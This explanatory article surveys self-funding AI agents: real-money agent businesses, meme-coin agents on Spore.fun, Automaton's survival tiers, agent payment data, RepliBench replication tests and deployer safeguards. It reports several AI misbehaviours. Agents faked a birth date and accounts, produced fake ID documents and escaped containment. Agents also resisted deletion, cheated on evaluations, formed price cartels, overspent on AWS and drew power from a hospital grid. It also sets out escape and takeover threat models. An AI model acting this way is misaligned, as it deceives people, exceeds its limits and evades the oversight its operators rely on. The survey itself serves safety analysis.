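Andon Labs has continued with larger ventures. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than $14,000 in sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). It then put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, and PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes a strong start. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report that a San Francisco store run by another agent, Luna, had no customers and was losing money fast. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its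 first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna also dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after people reminded it of an attendance policy that it had written and forgotten.

The most recent test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lets models choose their own businesses and trade with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages to customers and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money:

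| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Fable sold energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, but it spent more on advertising than it earned. Neon twice entered a false date of birth on a sign-up form, which Fable refused to do. Astra came first because it did very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. The losses don't include the cost of running the models. If each business had paid for its own model, Astra's businesses would have lost money even while idle.

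## Agents that pay for their own servers

A self-funding agent has to pay for the model that runs it, which Andon Labs' real-money businesses didn't do. Two projects, Spore.fun and Automaton, have released agents meant to fund themselves.

### What an agent needs to pay its own way

An agent can't easily open a bank account because banks check their customers' identity, but it can use a cryptocurrency wallet without such a check. Any person or program that has the wallet's secret key can spend the money in it. The agent can then rent computing from companies that accept cryptocurrency.

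The owner of a rented computer can normally read everything on it, including the key to the agent's wallet. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of the processor that prevents this by hiding the code and data inside it from the rest of the computer and from the owner. The owner can still switch the computer off, but can't take the agent's money.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define a self-funding agent as one that meets this condition over a chosen period, such as a week:

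expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

Any income counts, so an agent can meet the condition by selling a service or by selling a cryptocurrency token to speculators. (A token in this sense is a tradable digital coin, not a unit of text.)

Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, showed how much money speculation could involve. It posted absurd and provocative messages on X and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that GOAT, a meme coin associated with the chatbot, reached a total value of about $1 billion. A meme coin is a token whose price depends mostly on attention, and its total value is the latest price times the number of tokens, which can be far more than people have paid for them in total.

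### Spore.fun: thirteen births and thirteen deaths

Marvin Tong and the team at Phala, which rents out computers with secure enclaves, launched Spore.fun in December 2024. Each agent issues its own meme coin, promotes it on X and uses the proceeds to pay Phala for computing. If the coin's total value reaches $500,000, the agent reproduces. Its child gets a new wallet, a new coin and a copy of the parent's settings with random changes, such as how often it posts. An agent that doesn't reach the threshold within a set time, for example 14 days, shuts itself down, and its remaining money goes to a common fund.

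The threshold applies to the total value of the agent's coins at the latest price, not to the agent's income. If an agent issues a billion coins and the latest buyer pays $0.0005 for one, the total value is $500,000, even if the agent has received only a small part of that.

Hu and Rong collected 17,214 posts from January to April 2025, of which 16,268 were replies. They also traced agents' lives through blockchain records and held two hour-long interviews with core developers. All the posts came from the founding agent, the only survivor, so they are better evidence about that agent than about its descendants.

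| Generation | Agents | Average children per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the founder) | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

A population like this grows only while agents average more than one child each. After the third generation they no longer did, and the population began to shrink. By May 2025, all 13 descendants had shut down and only the founder was still running. The founder's coin had a total value of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072.

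Hu and Rong wanted to know whether contact with the outside world could prevent the plateau in novelty seen in closed systems such as Tierra. They acknowledge that Spore.fun's five generations did not show that it could.

### Speculators, snipers and repairs

The first two children, Adam and Eve, owed their early success largely to timing. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that both agents' coins attracted large sums almost as soon as they launched, before buyers had much chance to see what either agent could do. Later generations faced what Hu and Rong call a "meme-coin winter", which probably hurt them however well they promoted themselves.

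Traders known as snipers also took money that new agents needed. The agents launched their coins on Pump.fun, where the price of a new coin rises as people buy it, so the first buyers pay the least. Snipers, some of them bots, watched the public wallets that funded new launches and immediately bought up the cheap coins. This left little for ordinary buyers and little money to support the new agent. Hu and Rong report that snipers wiped out "Generation 1". They evidently number generations differently from the births above, since the founder survived.

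The developers' first fix spread the money across seven trial launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least, but ordinary buyers complained that this hurt them too. The second fix made the agent try launches one after another, abandon any with suspicious early purchases, and publish the coin's address only when buying looked natural.

Hu and Rong compare this contest with the arms race in Tierra, where the hosts evolved their defences. But people wrote the defences for Spore.fun's agents. The developers also kept a switch that could shut down any agent, and X could suspend an agent's account.

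The founder came closest to sustaining itself. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about a dollar an hour for one inexpensive model. At that rate, the founder's $114,072 in holdings would last 13 years if it could sell them at their stated value. However, this money came from speculation on a coin, not from customers paying for its work. The founder's descendants had the same source of income, and none lasted five months. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of money, usually a meme coin, which makes them fragile.

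The few later sources on Spore.fun suggest decline. FXEmpire's *Spore*, a price listing from a later September, priced the founder's coin at about $0.00012. If there are a billion coins, the usual number on Pump.fun, they were worth about $117,000 in total, roughly a tenth of their value in May 2025. The Grid's *Spore*, an undated directory entry, lists the project as active, but that doesn't show that any agent is running. There seems to be no published evidence that any agent was still running in 2026.

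### Two copies that disagreed

Adam and Eve started with identical code. After about two weeks of operating separately, a developer proposed letting the community add features to the agents' future children. Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features", while Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then set different rules for their descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, and Eve's would accept proposals from people and set aside fixed shares of their money for running costs and other purposes.

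Hu and Rong call the split a form of "cultural speciation", but they explain that the posts were a language model's output, shaped by each agent's memory, and not evidence of intent. Selection can't explain the difference between two identical copies. If each agent had picked yes or no at random, they would have disagreed half the time.

The agents' memories may still have affected their behavior. Each agent stored the messages it received, and trolls made an agent repeat an insult by sending it the insult many times. Researchers could separate the effect of memory from chance by asking each agent the same question fifty times, then swapping the two memories and asking again. So far, Adam and Eve are only two cases, and any difference their descendants inherited came from rules that Tong wrote.

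### Automaton: spending that follows the balance

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in 2026, is free software for launching a self-funding agent. On its first run, the agent creates a wallet and begins following a "genesis prompt" from its creator. It rents computing from Conway Cloud and pays in stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. Its balance determines how it operates:

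| Tier | Operation |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses a leading model and runs frequent scheduled checks |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any way to earn money |
| Dead | Stops when the balance reaches zero |

The Energy Society's agents kept writing at the same length no matter how much their tokens cost. Automaton deals with this problem by building the savings into its software, so a drop in an agent's spending is evidence only that the software works, not that the agent has learned to economize.

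A cheaper model doesn't always help an agent last longer. Suppose an agent has $20, spends $10 a day and earns $8. It loses $2 a day and will run out of money in ten days. With a cheaper model, it might spend $3 a day and earn $2, and so last 20 days. But if it can't earn anything with the cheaper model, it will run out in less than a week.

An agent with enough money can also copy itself by renting a second machine, putting money in the copy's wallet and writing the copy's genesis prompt. Copying does not necessarily make a lineage safer. In the earlier ruin example, an agent with 20 units has about a 2% chance of ever running out. If it gives 10 units to a copy, each has a 13% chance, and if their fortunes are independent, the chance that both run out is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 2% again. If both depend on the same market, as Spore.fun's agents did, the chance of losing both could be as high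 as 13%.

Every agent also receives a constitution of three ranked laws, which it can't edit and passes on to its copies. The first forbids harming people, including by deception or theft, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second requires the agent to earn its living through honest work and forbids spam and scams. The third forbids the agent from misrepresenting itself and gives its creator full rights to audit it, but under this law the agent owes strangers nothing.

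Locking the file protects the wording of the laws, but it doesn't ensure the model will obey them. FinBot-7, for example, often kept faking accounts after a warning. The critical tier has the agent seek "any path to revenue" just when it has the most to gain from breaking the laws. Conway Research's description of Automaton includes no test of whether agents obey the laws when they are short of money.

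Even an agent that has run for months may not have earned its upkeep, because its creator can add money with a single command. SourcePulse's *automaton* shows that the project had 4,524 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub about three months after it began. But the code had not changed for a month, and SourcePulse rated the project's responsiveness "Inactive". Neither the stars nor the pause shows whether any agent made money, and there seems to be no published measurement of this from later in 2026.

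### What operators and agents report

Most available figures come from operators or the agents themselves. They are weak evidence because nobody has checked them and their sources often want donations or publicity.

Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* presents an article by Fortune Cat, an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours. The agent had about $7.61 left and had created 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped. The article lists "revenue models that actually work" but gives no income figures, and it ends with a request for tips.

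*Building a Self-Sustaining AI*, by Koylan, describes ClawdBot, an agent apparently unconnected with Automaton. It reported earning nothing in 182 cycles. It looked for bounties, which are payments for improving software, and submitted more than 30 changes to open-source projects. Maintainers had accepted three, and 18 were still waiting for review. An agent like this may do useful work and still run out of money before anyone pays for the work.

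Running Unattended, a business that an AI agent runs with a $100 budget, had no income by the end of its second day. Two days is too short a time to judge it, but according to its log, a similar AI-run business still showed no revenue after about 200 days. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They don't give the agent's running costs, so it isn't clear whether it broke even.

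Tests by outside companies show how high those costs can be. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent 24 hours trying to expand an existing iPhone app. The app went from 61 to 66 users, but the agent brought in no new revenue. The business lost $447. Its cash fell by only $99.50, so the other $347.50 was presumably the cost of the model. At that rate, an agent would need to earn about $350 a day to pay for its computing alone.

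### Cheap agents on iLands

Agents on iLands, a platform where users create AI agents, have much lower costs. They pay for their activity with credits worth about a tenth of a cent each. In September 2026, iLands founder Kaixin Tang wrote in a post reproduced by Smith (2026) that more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of 230 credits a day, or about 23 cents. An agent that runs out enters "Deep Rest" and stops until it gets more credits. Only 173 agents were in this state.

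Despite that low number, the others may not have been earning their upkeep. New agents receive 3,000 to 10,000 credits, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average rate, and Tang said the company was also covering much of the real cost. iLands counted 77,508 active agents by 23 October. Nearly two-thirds must have joined in the previous six weeks, so many were probably still using their starting credits.

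Some agents find customers. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes buying an article from an agent called Sarah Kelly. The agent described the payment as its first income from outside the platform. If iLands passed on the full $8, the money would cover about five weeks of average use. But the agent estimated that it used from a few hundred to a few thousand credits a day, so the money might last only a few days.

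Other agents sent a lot of email and sold little. One called Yun told Futurism that it had received no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me" (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*). Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen offers in two days. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the agents did useless tasks and then begged for money.

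The agents' need for credits may have contributed to this, but Bottleneck Labs' agents sent mass emails even though they had almost no upkeep to pay. iLands could test the effect of upkeep by giving some agents unlimited credits and comparing how many strangers each group contacts.

### Independent counts of sales

The closest thing to an independent count comes from x402, a system that lets programs pay one another small amounts in stablecoins for data and other services. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou et al., 2026) examines 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million in total, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026.

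Most of these payments were not ordinary sales. About 21% were fictitious: wallets paid themselves, or money circulated within a closed group. Another 64% stayed within groups of linked wallets. In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which then returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded them. Faking sales costs almost nothing because the intermediaries that process the payments also cover the transaction fees.

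Ling and colleagues estimate that genuine sales were worth somewhere between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure counts only money that reached a service in the main x402 catalogue from a payer with no known link to it. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to just 811 payment addresses. Their total incomes were:

| Income received | Addresses |
|---|---|
| Any | 624 |
| At least $1 | 423 |
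| At least $10 | 249 |
| At least $50 | 134 |
| At least $100 | 97 |

A server that costs $5 a month would cost about $45 over the study period. Only around 134 addresses received enough to pay for one throughout, before any spending on a model. The number of agents that covered their costs this way could be much lower, because some addresses received money from linked wallets and others may belong to services run by people. But the count leaves out sellers that aren't in the catalogue, and newer sellers had fewer months of bills to pay.

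Later figures also suggest that most sellers earn little. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that 84,314 sellers received $639,049 through x402 on Base over 30 days in the summer of 2026. That averages about $7.60 each, or 25 cents a day, barely more than the average iLands agent spends. The typical seller probably received much less, since a few addresses took most of the payments in the earlier study. Jin and colleagues also did not separate real sales from operators' payments to themselves.

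The number of registered agents is an even poorer guide to how many support themselves. Automaton's agents register in a public directory called ERC-8004, which had more than 170,000 entries across three blockchains by May 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that most were placeholders. Only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file listing at least one service.

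Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could support itself on one profitable niche, and that falling computing costs should make more niches viable. These counts don't rule that out, because they measure payments received without subtracting the sellers' costs. A direct test would record each agent's sales, its full running costs and any money from its creator over several months.

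## What self-sustaining AI systems need and what deployers can decide

An agent that keeps itself running needs income, a way to hold money, computing power, and the ability to recover when something goes wrong.

### How RepliBench tests these needs

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI system would need to spread across the internet. Two groups of tests bear directly on upkeep. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on the first group, which covers obtaining money and computing power, but struggled with the second, which covers keeping access to that computing power over time.

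The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records a rise in the success rate on the institute's self-replication tests from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Newer models have improved further in laboratory tests.

An average like this can hide weak skills, which matter because an agent needs every skill at once. Suppose an agent needs four skills, and its success at each is independent of the others. If it succeeds at each 60% of the time, it succeeds at all four 13% of the time. If it always succeeds at two and succeeds at each of the others 20% of the time, its average is the same, but it succeeds at all four only 4% of the time.

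An agent also has to keep paying its bills, and a 95% chance of doing so each month gives it only a 54% chance of lasting a year. The institute ran its tests in simplified environments and warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could manage this in practice, or would try to.

Sourbut (2026) notes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that, in more recent real incidents, agents have broken into other people's systems and out of the environments meant to contain them. As of October 2026, he still considered a full escape from human control hypothetical. If an agent breaks out while its developer is still running it, the developer pays for its computing, but after a full escape the agent would have to find its own.

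### Identity checks and the price of computing

TechCrunch reported in December 2026 that paying for computing may be the main obstacle for agents that escape control. *Найбільшою перешкодою для розвитку ШІ є оплата обчислень* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian version of the report. Renting a server requires a payment method, and getting one usually means passing an identity check. When the institute first ran RepliBench, agents often produced fake identity documents that looked like crude drawings.

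TechCrunch describes payment as one of the hardest obstacles in those tests, while the institute found that by late 2025 models were best at obtaining money and computing power. The two accounts probably refer to different dates. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* also says models are increasingly able to pass identity checks in controlled tests, so this barrier seems to be weakening.

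An agent working for a verified customer may not face the barrier at all. Noda's *AWS Hands AI Agents a Wallet* reports that in May 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, began letting agents pay for data and services in stablecoins. If the account holder has passed an identity check, others know whom to hold responsible, but the check doesn't limit what the agent buys.

Some agents may try to steal computing power instead of earning money to pay for it. The search company Perplexity said in December that it had fended off an autonomous AI hacker that spent two weeks trying to steal access to Amazon's model service. The attack shows that theft is a realistic alternative and that ordinary security can sometimes stop it. It is not evidence of an agent trying to save itself, because people were directing agents of this kind, according to TechCrunch.

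The price of computing is a problem even for large companies. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Elon Musk complained about the cost of one personal agent and that OpenAI admitted its own, Dots, is "compute heavy". *Agentic AI Cost, Platforms, and Operational Discipline* (Trent, 2026) cites costs of $5 to $8 per software task for coding agents that run without limits.

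Long jobs are especially expensive, because the model keeps rereading the agent's history. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then over *n* steps the model reads:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 500 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the agent rereads its whole history every time, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. Doubling the length of a job therefore nearly quadruples the number of tokens the agent reads. Developers can reduce this by trimming the history, but the agent may then lose information it needs.

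Cheaper computing would lower an agent's upkeep, but also its rivals'. If the rivals cut their prices to match, the agent may be no closer to breaking even. It would gain most if it sold something few others could offer.

### Does survival pressure make agents cooperate?

If agents become able to cover their own running costs, the need to keep earning could affect how they treat people. Masumori and Ikegami hope that survival pressure could help align agents. This is plausible, because an agent that relies on others to stay active has a reason to cooperate with them.

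This depends on how much future business the agent would lose by cheating. Suppose it earns *v* per week from a customer, and each week there is a chance *s* that it will still be running and working for that customer the following week. Its expected future earnings from the customer are:

future earnings = *v* × *s*/(1 − *s*)

With *v* = 5 and *s* = 0.9, the agent's future earnings from the customer come to 45. If the agent can gain 20 more by cheating but loses the customer if caught, cheating pays only when the chance of being caught is below 44%. An agent that is almost out of money might have an *s* of only 0.5. Its future earnings are then 5, so cheating pays even if the customer is certain to find out.

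An agent under survival pressure therefore has less reason to deal fairly when it is closest to running out of resources. This fits Mohammadi and Yavari's finding that, in the scarcest condition, nearly half of the models took more power from a grid they knew served hospitals. But scarcity evidently encouraged some of the sharing in Zhang and Shang's simulation, where agents stopped giving one another energy when running out had no consequences. Agents that cooperate with one another may still harm people, as those that formed price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena did.

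Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is much more pessimistic in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs whenever things vary, their copies resemble them, and some variants spread more than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet these conditions as companies and armed forces compete, and that selection will favour systems that deceive people and gain power.

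The three conditions are easy to meet. Spore.fun's agents met them all, although their lineage died out. Agents don't have to fund themselves, because companies can select among models by running more copies of whichever earns the most.

It is less certain that selection leads to selfishness. In the simulation by Taylor-Davies and colleagues, selection favoured parents that fed their young. That result may not extend to how AI systems treat us because, as Hendrycks argues, they are not our relatives and may eventually have little to gain from us in return. In the Vending-Bench results, models that lied or fixed prices did not reliably earn more, so choosing models by their earnings would not yet consistently favour dishonest ones, but it would not remove them either.

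In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a similar worry, gradual disempowerment, that doesn't assume agents are selfish. They argued that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and support. If AI systems supply these instead, institutions may lose their reasons to look after people, even if every agent obeys the law.

In the formula, *v*, the amount an agent earns from people, therefore shrinks towards zero as the agent does more business with other agents. The optimistic argument then fails even for an agent with a large reserve. Speculators and human customers still supply much of the money that self-funding agents receive, so neither side's prediction has been properly tested. Researchers could start by tracking what share of agents' income comes from people and whether agents treat their customers differently as that share falls.

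### A separate economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, proposes designing the markets in which agents trade instead of letting them develop by accident. Its central concept is permeability, or how easily events in the agents' economy affect the human one. The paper cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden fall in US share prices. In a highly permeable economy, a similar crash among agents could cost people their savings.

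Upkeep could make such a crash worse. If agents hold their reserves in a coin whose price is falling, they have to sell more of it to pay the same bill, and their sales push the price down further.

One way to limit the damage is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving each user's agent the same amount of this currency and auctioning shared resources such as computing. They want the result to pass the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's "envy test". Suppose two agents start with 100 units each. One pays 70 for an hour of fast computing and keeps 30, while the other pays 60 for access to a dataset and keeps 40. The result passes if neither user would rather have the other's purchase and leftover money.

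If the market issued new currency regularly, an agent that made a bad purchase would get another chance, so it would be under less pressure to cheat. But a more capable agent could bid more skilfully with the same budget, and people without agents would have no say in the auction. No single deployer controls permeability, because it depends on what everyone else allows. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with supervised trials on small problems, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

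### Who holds the money, and what the agent is told to do with it

A deployer can let the agent spend from an account that a person controls, or give it a wallet that it alone controls. With the account, the person can stop payments if something goes wrong. According to the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building the agentic economy*, a merchant would need proof of whom such an agent is acting for, how much it may spend and between which dates. Most merchants can't yet check all this in one step, so the user often has to intervene, which removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

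Splunk's *The Agent Economy* warns that an agent may correctly sign a payment its owner didn't want, because an attacker can influence the agent's decision before it signs, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. An agent may also weaken its bargaining position by showing how much it can spend. Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that would let the agent show it can afford a purchase without revealing its total budget.

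The deployer must also decide whether upkeep is the agent's goal or only a limit on how it does its job. A limit is usually safer, since it gives the agent no reason to continue after the job is finished. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents rewarded in a virtual currency may find ways to collect it without achieving what the designers wanted. With a limit, however, somebody else has to notice when the money is running low and decide whether to add more.

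An agent may take resources it should leave alone even if it has no upkeep objective. The podcast host Robert Wiblin argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about solving problems, which could lead a model to seize extra computing power. He cites a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Deployers therefore need to restrict what an agent can access as well as what they ask it to do.

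### Spending caps

An agent that someone else pays for can have the opposite problem, with nothing to make it stop spending. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that ran up a $6,531.30 bill in 24 hours in May 2026. Its job was to scan DN42, a hobbyist network, and it rented five large AWS servers to do so. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the work.

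The agent had no spending limit and did not need anyone's approval. Either a limit or an approval step would probably have prevented most of the damage. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the community for donations to cover it.

A cap can also stop useful work. Trent notes that the cost of the same software task can vary by a factor of 30, depending on the route the agent takes. If the cheapest attempt costs $1, the most expensive could cost $30, and a $10 cap would cut it off even if it was about to succeed. The deployer could instead have the agent pause at $10 and ask for more, with a hard limit of $40. This takes some of the deployer's time, but only on the unusual runs that reach $10.

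### What happens at zero

When the budget runs out, the deployer can delete the agent or pause it reversibly. An agent that expects to resume has more future business to lose by cheating, so pausing should make desperate behavior less likely. The deployer should also back up the agent's work. In the *SurvAIval* tests, a coding agent resisted deletion far more often when its memory held the only copy of a clinic's notes.

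While an agent is paused, somebody still has to store its memory, and customers may be waiting for work they have already paid for. Trent advises giving agents fallbacks, which could mean handing unfinished orders to a person.

The same question arises when a market suspends an agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that can put a temporary hold on a suspicious account, with people reviewing the hardest cases. If upkeep charges continue during the hold, an innocent agent could run out of money before anyone clears it. The market could avoid this by pausing those charges too.

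### Taking back the surplus

An owner who regularly collects an agent's surplus limits how much the agent can lose, waste or use to gain influence. Tomašev and colleagues mention that designers of local community currencies similarly try to keep money circulating so that nobody hoards it. However, collecting the surplus also stops the agent from building up savings in good times.

The agent in the earlier ruin example, which gained a unit with probability 0.55 and otherwise lost one, was fairly safe starting with 20 units only because its reserve could keep growing. If the owner takes everything above 20 units, the agent is certain to be ruined eventually, because a long enough losing streak will come.

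We can work out how long this takes on average. At the maximum reserve, *N*, only a loss changes the agent's balance, so it takes 1/0.45 steps on average to fall one level. From any lower level, the average time to fall one level is:

1/0.45 + (0.55/0.45) × the average time to fall one level from the level above

Adding up the times for all *N* levels gives:

average steps until ruin = 10 × [5.5 × ((0.55/0.45)^*N* − 1) − *N*]

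| Reserve the agent may keep | Average steps until ruin | If each step is a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 254 | 8 months |
| 20 | 2,788 | 7.6 years |
| 30 | 22,285 | 61 years |

An owner who lets the agent keep 20 units would collect about 299 units on average before the agent ran out, and could use 20 of them to restart it. Collecting the surplus is therefore reasonable if the owner is willing to refill the budget occasionally. These figures assume steady odds, though, and the agent could run out much sooner in a falling market.

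### Copies

Copying can help an agent serve more customers, but each copy adds to the total that can be spent. Ten copies, each with a daily cap of $20, can spend $200 a day. A deployer who allows copying should set one cap for the whole group, although the copies would then have to coordinate their spending.

Copies can also give one user more than their share of a common resource. Suppose 100 users each have one agent, and a market divides its currency equally among agents. A user who secretly registers nine more would receive 10/109 of the currency, or about 9% instead of 1%. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack.

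Tomašev and colleagues suggest tying each share to proof that the agent's controller is a unique person. Some systems establish uniqueness by having people vouch for one another, and Worldcoin scans their irises. Such checks exclude people who can't or won't take part, and they don't stop an agent from copying itself with money it has earned.

### Who is liable

If an agent causes harm, a court may have to decide whether its developer, deployer or user is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues list possible causes, including a flawed model, faulty instructions, an attack by another agent, and a problem that arises only when several agents interact. They recommend tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators can trace the cause. This requires more record-keeping and reduces privacy.

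One proposal is to treat a group of agents that causes harm as a single accountable entity, as the law does with a company, so that victims don't have to prove which agent was at fault. But an entity with $500 can't pay for $6,000 of damage, so the rule would protect victims only if an owner or insurer also had to pay. Making deployers pay would give them a reason to set spending caps, though it could also discourage small operators.

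Existing law covers some of this. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the US law firm Fenwick, predicts that a mixture of AI rules, financial regulation and general law will govern payments by agents. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognises contracts formed by software agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. California's AB 316, in effect since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. A deployer who gives an agent its own wallet may therefore lose control of the money but remain responsible for how the agent spends it.
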